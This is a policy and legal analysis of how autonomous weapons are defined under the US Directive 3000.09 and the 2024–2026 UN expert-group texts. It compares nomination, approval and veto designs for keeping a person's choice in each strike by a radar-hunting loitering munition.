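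### Sorting existing weapons

The table shows who fixes the kind, the group and the individual for six types of weapon. Its last column applies the American definitions.

| Weapon | Kind | Group | Individual | Under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Designers, long before use | Nobody | Nobody; the victim's step sets it off | Not covered |
| Close-in defence gun | Designers and crew, before switching it on | Nobody, unless the crew has already seen the incoming missiles | The gun, just before firing | Autonomous, supervised |
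| Sensor-fused munition fired at a column | Designers, before firing | The person who orders the attack, just before firing | The submunition, as it falls | Semi-autonomous, if only the column is within reach |
| Missile searching an area for a class of vehicle | Programmers and operator, before launch | Nobody | The missile, in flight | Autonomous |
| Drone that homes in after lock-on | Operator, at lock-on | Operator, at lock-on | Operator, at lock-on | Semi-autonomous |
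| Network of sensors, software and launchers | Programmers and commanders, before the operation | Nobody, unless commanders name a formation | The software, before a launcher fires | Autonomous, if the whole network counts as one weapon system |

Sari would not say that a mine selects a target, because it typically reacts to whoever disturbs it and does not compare candidates. This is reasonable for a pressure-plate mine, although a person's weight will set one off and a hare's will not. It is less convincing for the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that attacked submarines but not surface ships. Whether or not we call this selection, no person chooses the individual victim of either kind of mine.

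The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships, searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without help from the crew. The sailors who switch it on usually know what kind of object it will shoot at, and because the sea is mostly empty, this tells them a lot about what it will hit. If they saw four missiles approaching before switching it on, they have arguably selected those missiles as a group of targets.

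Writers also disagree about which step counts as selection. *Warfare* describes how Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, detects and identifies an object, which it calls selection, and then determines from the object's speed and direction whether it is worth hitting, which it calls engagement. In Sari's narrow sense, selection is the second step. A rule that required human input only for "selection" would therefore apply to different steps depending on whose definition its drafters used.

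A sensor-fused munition is a shell or bomb that releases smaller charges above the ground. Each charge scans the area below as it falls and fires a metal slug at a vehicle that matches its target profile. If an officer fires the shell at a column of vehicles under observation, the officer has selected that group, and where each charge falls largely determines which vehicles it hits. An officer who fires the same shell at a crossroads because enemy vehicles often pass there has selected only a type of target. Inspecting the shell would not show which of these ways it will be used.

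The missile that searches an area is the clearest case of a machine choosing the individual target. LOCAAS, an American weapon that never entered service, would have worked this way, as would Sari's more independent version of the SPICE-250. The choice is most clearly a person's with the drone that homes in after lock-on. *Warfare* gives a similar example, a self-aiming rifle that may decide when to shoot but won't fire until a person has selected the target.

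Networks are harder to classify because different parts may select the target and attack it. For example, an unarmed drone might watch a road while software at a distant base identifies a shape on it as an enemy launcher and sends the coordinates to a rocket battery, which fires automatically. No person chose the launcher, but the software applies no force and the rocket battery doesn't select the target. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapon systems, so someone who examined each part separately might conclude that it doesn't cover the selection.

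The draft text in the United Nations talks describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components. Sari reads this as recognition that the weapon's functions may be spread across several parts. CSIS goes further and argues that the law should treat the software connecting sensors to weapons as itself a weapon system. A sensible way to set the boundary is to work backwards from the explosion until we reach a person who chose that target, and to count everything in between as part of the weapon. If an officer at the base has to approve each launcher as a target, the boundary is at that approval, and the software used before it is decision support.

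### Has the author of the profile already selected?

Some people would reject the claim in the table that a machine determines the individual target. They would say that whoever wrote the target profile selected every target that fits it, and the weapon merely carries out that choice. Britain took a similar position in 2018 when, as Sari reports, it said at the Geneva talks that weapons like the Phalanx detect targets using parameters a controller has specified, and do not select targets by their own reasoning.

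This view is most plausible when the weapon will attack everything that fits the target description. Suppose the air force sends enough munitions to destroy every radar of a certain model in the district. The munitions don't choose between the radars, because they will attack all of them. The operator has chosen each radar in the same sense that someone who orders all of an author's novels has chosen each novel, even if they can't list the titles.

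But even in this case the munitions still have to determine which objects fit the profile, and they can get it wrong. With one munition and three radars, the profile also doesn't determine which radar is hit. The same operator could load the same profile, draw the same search area and launch at the same minute, and the munition would kill different people depending on which crew switched on its radar first. The profile describes only a kind of object, so picking out a particular one also requires facts about the world, which in version B only the munition detects.

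The operator in version B doesn't know which radar the munition will strike, and so can't find out what is next to it. Defenders of the profile can reply that ordinary bombing involves ignorance too, and it's true that a pilot who bombs a bridge doesn't know who is crossing it. But the pilot knows which bridge it is, and can find out whether there is a school beside it. Choosing a kind of target is a weighty decision, and whoever writes the profile should have to defend it. But that choice doesn't select an individual target, and the directive's definitions don't count it as target selection.

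A description can pick out an individual if the user knows that only one thing fits it. A user who knows that a single radar is working in the district, and draws the search area tightly around it, has therefore selected that radar, because the user can say which radar the munition will hit. Militaries already use anti-radiation missiles this way. Sari's example is the American HARM, which a crew can fire at a radar it has already identified and which then homes in on the radar's signal. The directive allows this method for missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews use tactics which "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

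That wording implies that the method can fail. If a second radar starts transmitting inside the search area, the munition may dive on that radar, which the user did not select. The directive leaves it to testing and tactics to determine how confident the user must be that there is only one radar. Widening the search area by a few kilometres can mean that the user is selecting a kind of target rather than an individual one, even though the weapon has not changed.

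In the opposite case, version A has software that sifts forty signals and puts one box on the screen. The operator who clicks on the box has selected an individual target, because the operator can point to it and the munition won't strike without the click. But the software narrowed forty signals to one, and the operator only decided whether to strike that one. If the software had drawn the box around a different radar, the operator might well have clicked on that instead.

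## How the United Nations talks define the functions and the human role

Governments have been trying to define how much of the target selection a person must do. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block wording it opposes.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. Over 30 days of formal meetings he kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations argued. In September 2026 he presented the result to the committee preparing the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The group's task, he explained, had been to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind it would be, so nothing the group agreed is binding yet.

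### Two meanings of "identify"

In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a description of these weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It included the words "identify and/or select, and engage" (Article 36, 2025), so a weapon that selected and attacked a target by itself fitted the description, regardless of who had identified the target. By September 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had shortened the list to "select and engage", the two functions the ICRC usually names. Varella (2025) reported that several delegations at that month's session supported the shorter list, while a few insisted on restoring "identify".

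The debate then showed that delegations meant different things by the word. Some used it for building a target profile in advance, and others for recognising, during the operation, an object that matches an existing profile. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University pointed out the confusion and warned that the first meaning would radically narrow the range of weapons under discussion.

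The word "and" narrows the definition, because a weapon does not count as autonomous if a person identifies, selects or engages the target. Under the first meaning, the Harpy would not be an autonomous weapon, because people wrote its library of radar signals. The Phalanx gun and the CAPTOR mine would be excluded for the same reason. Only a machine that could write its own target profiles would qualify, and the ICRC told the session that many autonomous weapons cannot do this.

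The second meaning is much safer, but it doesn't fully remove the problem. In the United Nations transcript of another session, a delegation that shared the concerns of Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland described a weapon whose users only identify targets, while the machine selects and engages them. For example, analysts might label three emitters as missile radars and leave a munition to select which one to hit. If all three functions have to be autonomous, the definition doesn't cover that munition, even though its selection determines which radar crew is killed.

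On the last day of the September session, in den Bosch proposed a compromise that the ICRC had drafted. It restored "identify" to the list and explained the word in a subparagraph. France objected that defining "identify" could fail in the same way as earlier attempts to define "lethal", and the session ended without agreement.

The next draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, solved the main problem without a definition. It lists "identify, select, and engage" but adds that a system counts even if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". Version B therefore counts, even though its operator sets such parameters by loading a profile. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January at which in den Bosch explained his changes to observers. A later version from 2026, which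 Sari quotes, kept the three functions and changed the wording around them.

| Version | Functions | How the parts belong together | Whose intervention is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "integrated combination" | "a human user" |
| September 2025 | "select and engage" | "integrated combination" | "a human user" |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | "functionally integrated combination" | "a human operator" |
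| June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | "functionally integrated technological components" | "a human operating the system" |
| September 2026, adopted | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "operating together" | "a human being operating the system" |

### What paragraph 25 covers

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

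Sari quotes the adopted wording in the EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together". Such a system must be able to find its own target, choose it and attack it, causing "loss of life", while the person operating it does nothing to intervene.

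The definition depends on a system's capability. Before the adoption, in den Bosch put several shared understandings on record, which appear in the United Nations transcript of the session. One was that a system's intended purpose or primary function makes no difference. The group had considered proposals to use these criteria but had not adopted them. Ireland, for one, had called a test based on design another loophole. A manufacturer therefore can't take a dual-mode weapon like the Mini Harpy out of the category by describing its autonomous mode as a backup.

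The phrase "operating together" replaced the language of functional integration. A delegate in another United Nations transcript had suggested it as a simpler way to express the same idea, and in den Bosch said that the meaning hadn't changed. Sari doubts this. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two could still be "operating together".

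Sari's more serious example is a network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program checks it, and whichever launcher is free fires. The parts that do each job may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can know in advance which combination is the weapon. Because the test is capability, a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. States bound by Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality, and Sari asks whether they would have to review such a sensor too.

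This is a real difficulty for the lawyer who carries out the review. But the looser wording has an advantage on the question of who chose the target, because it makes it harder for a state to examine each part of a network separately and conclude that none of them is an autonomous weapon.

The phrase **loss of life** is left over from a dispute that is more than ten years old. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal", which is part of the group's official mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Switzerland and many others thought it didn't belong, arguing that the law of armed conflict doesn't sort weapons by whether they kill, and that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than a feature of the weapon.

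The compromise consists of a main sentence and a subparagraph on the weapon's effects. The main sentence mentions loss of life, as South Korea and others had asked, but requires only that the system be capable of causing it. The December version of the subparagraph kept a system in the category even when its user only wanted to destroy an object. Version B therefore falls within the category even if the radar's crew is absent. A device that could jam a radar but couldn't kill anyone would fall outside it.

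**No intervention by the person operating the system** is the element closest to the proposal for real-time input. A Phalanx meets this element because it can fire while the sailor watching it does nothing. A munition that physically can't dive until an operator consents does not, even if the operator takes only two seconds to approve whatever the software suggests. Paragraph 25 sets no minimum for how much the person has to see or understand.

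The December draft referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted sentence omits those words, which makes it slightly easier to argue that a person who launches the weapon has already intervened. That reading would leave no weapons in the category, since somebody launches or switches on every weapon, and it is hard to reconcile with the rule about people who set parameters.

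### When people have chosen a group

The first sentence of paragraph 25(a) keeps a weapon in the category even if people have determined a set of possible targets or their characteristics, but the second excludes it if they have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The American directive draws a similar line, and the argument in Geneva was over where to put the word "specific".

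In the debate of 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", which the ICRC had also suggested. Bangladesh gave the clearest reason. A specific group might be a broad category within which the machine selects the individual targets, whereas a group of specific targets consists of individuals that a person has chosen. Its delegate said that "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets". No other contribution came closer to the proposal for real-time input, although Bangladesh didn't say how long before the strike a person has to choose. Spain thought a second "specific" added nothing, but could accept it if it stayed where in den Bosch had put it.

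In den Bosch kept his word order but gave Bangladesh part of what it wanted in a recorded understanding. On 4 September he said that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. The exception doesn't apply if they have named only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in it to attack. The column on the coast road is therefore a specific group, while version B's type of radar is only a class of targets.

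Ireland's delegate objected that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the further it goes. Brazil had proposed tying the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, New Zealand and Panama supported this. In den Bosch's recorded understanding specifies who has to determine the group but not how long their decision remains valid. If an ambulance then joined the column, a state could still maintain that its officer had determined the group and that the weapon was outside the category. The ordinary law of armed conflict would apply to the attack, but the additional measures in the GGE's report would not.

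The exception also conflicts somewhat with the test of capability, because the main sentence is about what a machine can do, while the exception is about what people did before a particular attack. A Mini Harpy with both modes can choose which radar to attack, but in a given attack the operator may have already marked one for it. In den Bosch said that delegations should read the sentence and its subparagraphs as a single package, which doesn't settle the case. The most workable reading is probably that the exception covers the attack but leaves the machine in the category, so the state still has to test and review it.

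### What became of human control

Paragraph 25 identifies a class of weapons but neither permits nor forbids them. Paragraph 36, on control and human judgement, is the central provision on the human role. Most of the bargaining in the last week concerned this paragraph and those around it.

The December draft had started from a general requirement. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use of these weapons complied with international law. States were then to take five measures:

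- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
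- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

In den Bosch described the final version as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and as specifying how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch agrees that the report affirms the need for both control and judgement. The final version therefore kept the structure but lost much of the detail around it.

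The first limit to be dropped was the one confining these weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, objected that the July draft no longer included it. The paper asked the group to restore that limit and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It still called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations, and urged states to keep its level of detail on human judgement and control.

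The revised draft that in den Bosch circulated on 3 September omitted the paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum and warned against weakening it further.

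More text was cut in the final two days. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final report does not mention design and development or ethical considerations, and it refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier versions covered all international law. In den Bosch's phrase, which refers to law applicable in armed conflict, is slightly broader, but by either account the text no longer covers the human rights rules that govern police use of force outside a war.

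The report also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These were not in the December draft but were added during 2026, and in den Bosch was still trying on 3 September to keep them by spelling out what each one required.

Two of these losses matter particularly for the clinic. The first is traceability and explainability, which would have helped investigators find out why a munition dived on one radar and not another. The second is the December draft's express instruction that states take its requirements into account in design and development. The proposal for real-time input is a design rule. The final report still contains legal reviews and other measures for different stages of a weapon's life, but a state that wanted to add a design rule would have less text to build on.

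The order of the words may also matter. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but the Turkish delegate and in den Bosch both spoke of "control and human judgment" when describing the final text. In the newer order, "human" need not apply to "control", so a state could say that software keeping the munition inside its search area is a form of control and that the human judgement took place at headquarters. Nobody on record has drawn that conclusion, and it would fit poorly with in den Bosch's description of the report as being about the human role.

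### Whether the report requires real-time input

The structure of the Geneva report makes it fairly clear that it does not require a person's real-time consent before every attack by a lethal autonomous weapon system. Under paragraph 25, such a system can identify, select and engage targets without intervention, so a weapon that needs consent before every attack is outside the category. If the report required this consent for every lethal autonomous weapon system, no weapon could belong to the category and also comply, and the measures on testing, training and deactivation would have nothing to apply to.

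The December draft uses "real-time" once, in connection with machine learning that might alter a mission. Version B could have met nearly all of the draft's measures, since its operator sets the limits and makes the legal assessment before launch. The deactivation requirement contains an "and/or", so a munition with no radio link would have satisfied it by destroying itself when its time ran out.

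Türkiye put this reading on record just before the adoption. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That statement alone doesn't rule out a requirement of human input for selection and engagement, because such input would be neither constant nor required at every phase. But Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) leaves room for autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. If selecting a radar is one of those functions, version B is allowed. Türkiye's statement doesn't bind the other parties, though in den Bosch then asked for further comments and no delegation spoke up to disagree.

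Russia went further at the preparatory meeting the following week. It called human control an important element in complying with the law, but held that states should decide its specific forms and methods. It also saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. If each state chooses the form of control, one may require an operator to approve every strike while another requires approval only of the mission plan, and both can report that they have complied.

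Austria told the same meeting that humans "must always remain in control" and that a patchwork of national interpretations would undermine the law. It said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the result fell well below its expectations. But Austria didn't ask for human input before each attack either. It wanted the agreed elements, with their gaps, to become the basis for treaty negotiations.

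The campaigners make the strongest connection between control and responsibility. In its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots holds that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. The coalition treats users' understanding of how a system functions as a key component of that control, so it welcomed the draft's provisions on clear interfaces, instructions and training. This requirement differs from a consent button, which an operator of version A can press without understanding what the software has filtered out. A well-trained operator of version B may understand the munition very well and still be unable to choose its target.

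The ICRC's August paper makes two additions, both about what the weapons may attack, and doesn't ask for real-time input as a general rule. So the states and organisations that pressed for stronger rules mostly wanted bans on some targets, limits on use and a treaty containing these rules. The stricter proposal about design has sympathisers in Geneva, including Bangladesh, but it was not the position Russia and the United States had to defeat.

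### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Support for a treaty had grown quickly by then. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, a majority. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

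A majority cannot force a decision under a consensus rule. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes an all-night session that broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny attributes the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States.

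The parties agreed instead to keep drafting. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the expert group will work on the document until 2028 and recommend whether it should have legal force. The states that want a treaty therefore have two more years to argue for one, but a single government can again block it.

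## How a weapon can be made to depend on human input

The definition adopted in Geneva excludes any weapon that can't identify, select and engage a target without a person's intervention. Engineers could build the radar-hunting munition to require intervention, but "intervention" can mean searching a district for a radar, clicking on a box, or not pressing a stop button.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

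A weapon depends on human input to attack if it does not attack when its operator gives none. Suppose the operator of a loitering munition falls asleep at the console. A munition that depends on input circles until it runs out of power and hits nothing, while one that the operator only supervises finds a radar and dives at it. In both cases, an operator who is awake has a screen, a radio link and the power to prevent a strike, which is probably why people call both arrangements human control.

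The difference matters most when an operator gets tired or a radio link drops out. With a dependent weapon, the attacker usually loses the chance to strike a target, while with a supervised weapon a mistaken strike can go ahead. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) that an attack which proceeds unless someone intervenes undermines the presumptions in international humanitarian law (IHL) that protect civilians. One of these is that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

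When a weapon depends on human input, its use guarantees only that someone acted, possibly without thinking. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the Geneva talks as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any.

The American rule requires a weapon to stop or obtain more input if it can't keep to its intended time and area. Firlej and Taeihagh treat this as direct human control, but it is a limited form of dependence because it applies only once the weapon has departed from the plan. The rule wouldn't have helped the patients in the clinic, since the radar next door was inside the search area and the munition struck it within the time limit.

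### Nomination: the person picks the target

Version A, as first described, is a nomination design, and the operator's order covers one radar. If that radar's crew switches it off and another radar starts transmitting two streets away, the operator has to mark the new one before the munition can attack it.

Software can help by listing candidate targets, as long as the operator still chooses among them. Sharkey would accept this if operators had enough time to think about each candidate, but warns that people tend to take the top item on a ranked list.

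A person can also nominate a group of targets. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini describe missiles that a person fires together at several vehicles already identified as targets. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as the highest level of human control, because an order to destroy a specific line of tanks leaves little for the missiles to decide.

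Nominations of groups can go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The American rules don't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. Just Security thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement, which seems right, because the commander chose a formation and the drones would have to identify which vehicles in the area had belonged to it. A cautious designer would make the commander's consent lapse when the group breaks up, and in any case after a fixed number of minutes.

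A munition that needs an operator to mark its target doesn't attack if the radio link fails before the operator has done so. If the link fails afterwards, the outcome depends on the design. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection, according to Just Security. Such a strike still depends on human input because a person chose the target, but that person can no longer call it off if, for example, an ambulance arrives. Sharkey considers a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack necessary for meaningful control. To meet that condition throughout the flight, the munition would have to break off its attack whenever the link dropped, so an enemy could protect the target by jamming the link.

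### Approval: the person must consent to the machine's pick

In an approval design, the software finds a radar, draws a box around it and displays a label such as "missile radar". The operator presses yes or no. The munition doesn't attack if the operator presses nothing, so this design also satisfies the proposal for real-time input.

Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the chief executive of Anduril, an American company, said that once its Altius drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Anduril has nevertheless marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", a phrase that normally describes supervision.

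An operator who only approves targets relies heavily on what the screen shows. In a nomination design, the operator would probably notice the clinic while searching the street for the radar, but in an approval design the camera may already have zoomed in on the antenna, leaving the clinic out of the picture. Sharkey rejects approval designs, mainly because people come to trust the machine's proposals and stop looking for evidence against them.

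Pressing the same "yes" button might authorise an attack on only the emitter in the box, or on every emitter of that type in the district for the next hour. The broader permission doesn't count as real-time human input, because the munition then works like version B, except that the operator clicks after launch instead of before it.

Designers can limit the operator's consent to one emitter, one location and a short period. If the radar stops transmitting, or the munition hasn't begun its dive within a minute, the consent lapses and the operator has to look again. These limits are especially important for weapons that stay in the air for a long time. The Harpy NG, a newer model of the Harpy, can search an area for up to nine hours (Amoroso and Tamburrini, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*), so consent given at launch could be that old when the weapon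 strikes.

If the link fails before the operator consents, the munition keeps circling. If it fails between consent and impact, the designer faces the same choice as with nomination.

### Veto: the machine proceeds unless the person stops it

In a veto design, the munition attacks unless the operator stops it. For example, the console might show the radar that the munition has targeted and count down from ten seconds. An operator who sees a clinic nearby can press stop and spare the patients, but if the operator is busy with another munition or presses stop too late, the attack goes ahead. The proposal for real-time input excludes this design because the operator only supervises the attack.

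The operator gives permission only once, by activating the weapon. That permission covers every target the software selects until someone switches the weapon off or its operating time runs out. Nobody consents to individual strikes, so there is no consent to lapse if circumstances change.

Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether a weapon is under human control if the operator has very little time to override it. They think the answer depends on more than technology, because operators also need to know when to use the veto. For example, an operator under attack from an enemy's autonomous weapon may see their own weapon attacking targets outside its original selection. If the operator stops it, the enemy's weapon can continue its attack. Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidance on such decisions in the American directive of 2012.

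In the simplest veto design, the munition also attacks if the link fails, because no stop signal can reach it, and the design then becomes version B. To prevent this, a designer could make the munition attack only while it keeps receiving a signal from the console. But the console could keep sending that signal while the operator slept, so the attack would depend on the radio link rather than the operator.

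McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, finds that IHL does not explicitly require a specific type or degree of human intervention. People must still be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations in the operation. By that standard, a veto with a two-minute countdown and a view of the whole street might protect the clinic better than an approval given in four seconds on a close-up of an antenna, though a veto gives no protection if the operator is absent or distracted.

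### A scale of control with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of five levels adapted from Sharkey's. They keep his ordering but reach different conclusions about what to allow.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
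| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | By agreed exception |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | Unacceptable | By agreed exception, for defence only |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful control |

Nomination designs are at levels 1 and 2, approval at level 3, veto at level 4 and version B at level 5. Sharkey describes level 4 as giving the person only "restricted time to veto", while Amoroso and Tamburrini don't mention time in their version. Part of their disagreement may be about how much time a supervisor has.

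Amoroso and Tamburrini think that any single rule for all weapons will be too permissive or too strict. They criticise the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack. Planning might provide enough control when the existence and location of targets are known beforehand, but not when targets appear during the operation, especially among civilians. However, a rule that required close control of every weapon could outlaw defences against rockets and shells, even though nobody has disputed that these defences are lawful.

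They therefore propose levels 1 and 2 as the default for every weapon, with exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally. Each exception would be an if-then rule, in which the "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part specifies the level of control required.

Level 3 could be enough for a target that planners have already chosen and located, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It could also be enough in places such as deserts or the high seas if no civilians are present. The person giving approval could then check whether any of the enemy had surrendered or been wounded. Level 4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, when they protect people from incoming shells and rockets. Loitering, machine learning and swarming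 would be reasons to prefer levels 1 and 2, because they can make a weapon less predictable.

Level 5 would be ruled out unless the limits on time and space were so tight that every targeting decision could be traced to a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think that a "kill box", an area in which a missile may search for targets, meets this condition. Their example is the Brimstone, a British missile. The missile can't loiter, so whoever fires it has to be convinced that there are valid targets in the box, but the missile still selects which one to hit.

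The munition that hunts mobile radars loiters over a district containing clinics, and nobody knows in advance where a radar will appear. The munition fits none of Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions, so under their default the operator would have to choose the target. A design in which the operator only approves a target the munition has selected would fail that default, though it would satisfy the proposal for real-time input. A Phalanx firing under supervision would not satisfy the proposal but could qualify for one of the exceptions.

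The line between levels 2 and 3 may be hard to maintain in practice. If the software lists one missile radar and two airport radars, the operator formally chooses among three targets but has only one plausible choice. The exception for planned targets is easier to defend than it first appears, because people pick the target during planning and confirm it shortly before the strike.

### Three roles for the person

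Amoroso and Tamburrini derive these levels from three roles they think humans must keep. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. As an "accountability attractor", a person makes it possible to hold someone legally responsible if an attack by the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

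Nomination allows the operator to fill all three roles if the screen shows enough and there is time to look. The operator can notice the clinic, has ordered a strike on an identifiable radar, and has personally decided to attack its crew.

When a weapon needs an operator's approval, the operator can still refuse, and investigators can find out who consented. The operator is the moral agent behind the decision if they examine the street and think about the people in it before pressing yes, even though the software made the suggestion. Pressing yes forty times in a row arguably leaves the decision to the software. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want weapons to present their data in terms people can understand and to explain their proposals, and want armies to train operators not to trust machines blindly.

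A veto works best as a fail-safe, because an alert supervisor can catch a malfunction. But no person decides to attack the particular target, and investigators would have to base a case on the supervisor's failure to act. The lack of a human decision matters less when a ship's gun fires at a missile with nobody aboard. If the gun mistakes an aircraft for a missile, however, it could kill the crew without anyone having decided to attack them. The safety of the defensive exception therefore depends on how well the gun can tell aircraft from missiles and whether the supervisor can stop a mistaken attack in time.

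### Why dependence is hard to guarantee

A weapon may depend on human input because of orders or policy, a software setting, or the way it was built. Orders and policy are the weakest of these constraints because a commander who is losing a battle can change them within hours. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

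Software settings are sturdier, but someone can usually change them too. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an earlier version of the Brimstone missile worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the Afghanistan campaign. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that people could select targets with a laser. The modified missile had both modes, so it allowed people to select targets but didn't require it. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly also has a fully autonomous mode, although it seems nobody had activated it by 2019.

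The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The Department of Defense also forbids commanders to modify such a weapon for autonomous use without specific approval. This rule constrains a disciplined force, but it does not require that the weapon be unable to attack without human input, and an enemy or a foreign buyer has no reason to obey it.

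Outsiders have great difficulty checking whether a weapon depends on human input. A radar destroyed with an operator's consent looks the same as one destroyed without it. Analysts still disagree about whether the Kargu munitions in Libya attacked autonomously, and the manufacturer disputes that they did. Inspecting a weapon before use isn't conclusive either, because inspectors can watch a munition wait for consent in a thousand trials without learning whether it has another mode or whether its owner will install new software after they leave.

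Permissions can also widen without any change to the weapon. Anduril describes its drones as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems" under a single operator. Suppose an operator controls twenty munitions and each proposes a target every ten minutes. The operator must then review 120 proposals an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each without rest. The unit will be tempted to let one click cover a whole battery of radars, then every radar in a valley, then every radar of that model until nightfall. Each step saves work and may look reasonable when the enemy is firing. At the last step, the operator chooses only a kind of target, and the software picks the individual radars.

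### Checking the human step

The United States hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, but it conducts them anyway. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that reviewers ask whether a treaty or customary rule prohibits the weapon, whether it inherently causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Reviewers can also attach conditions, which an armed force can write into its training and rules of engagement. A condition could limit each click to one target, for example. But the standard questions don't establish whether the weapon needs its operator, since versions A and B could both pass.

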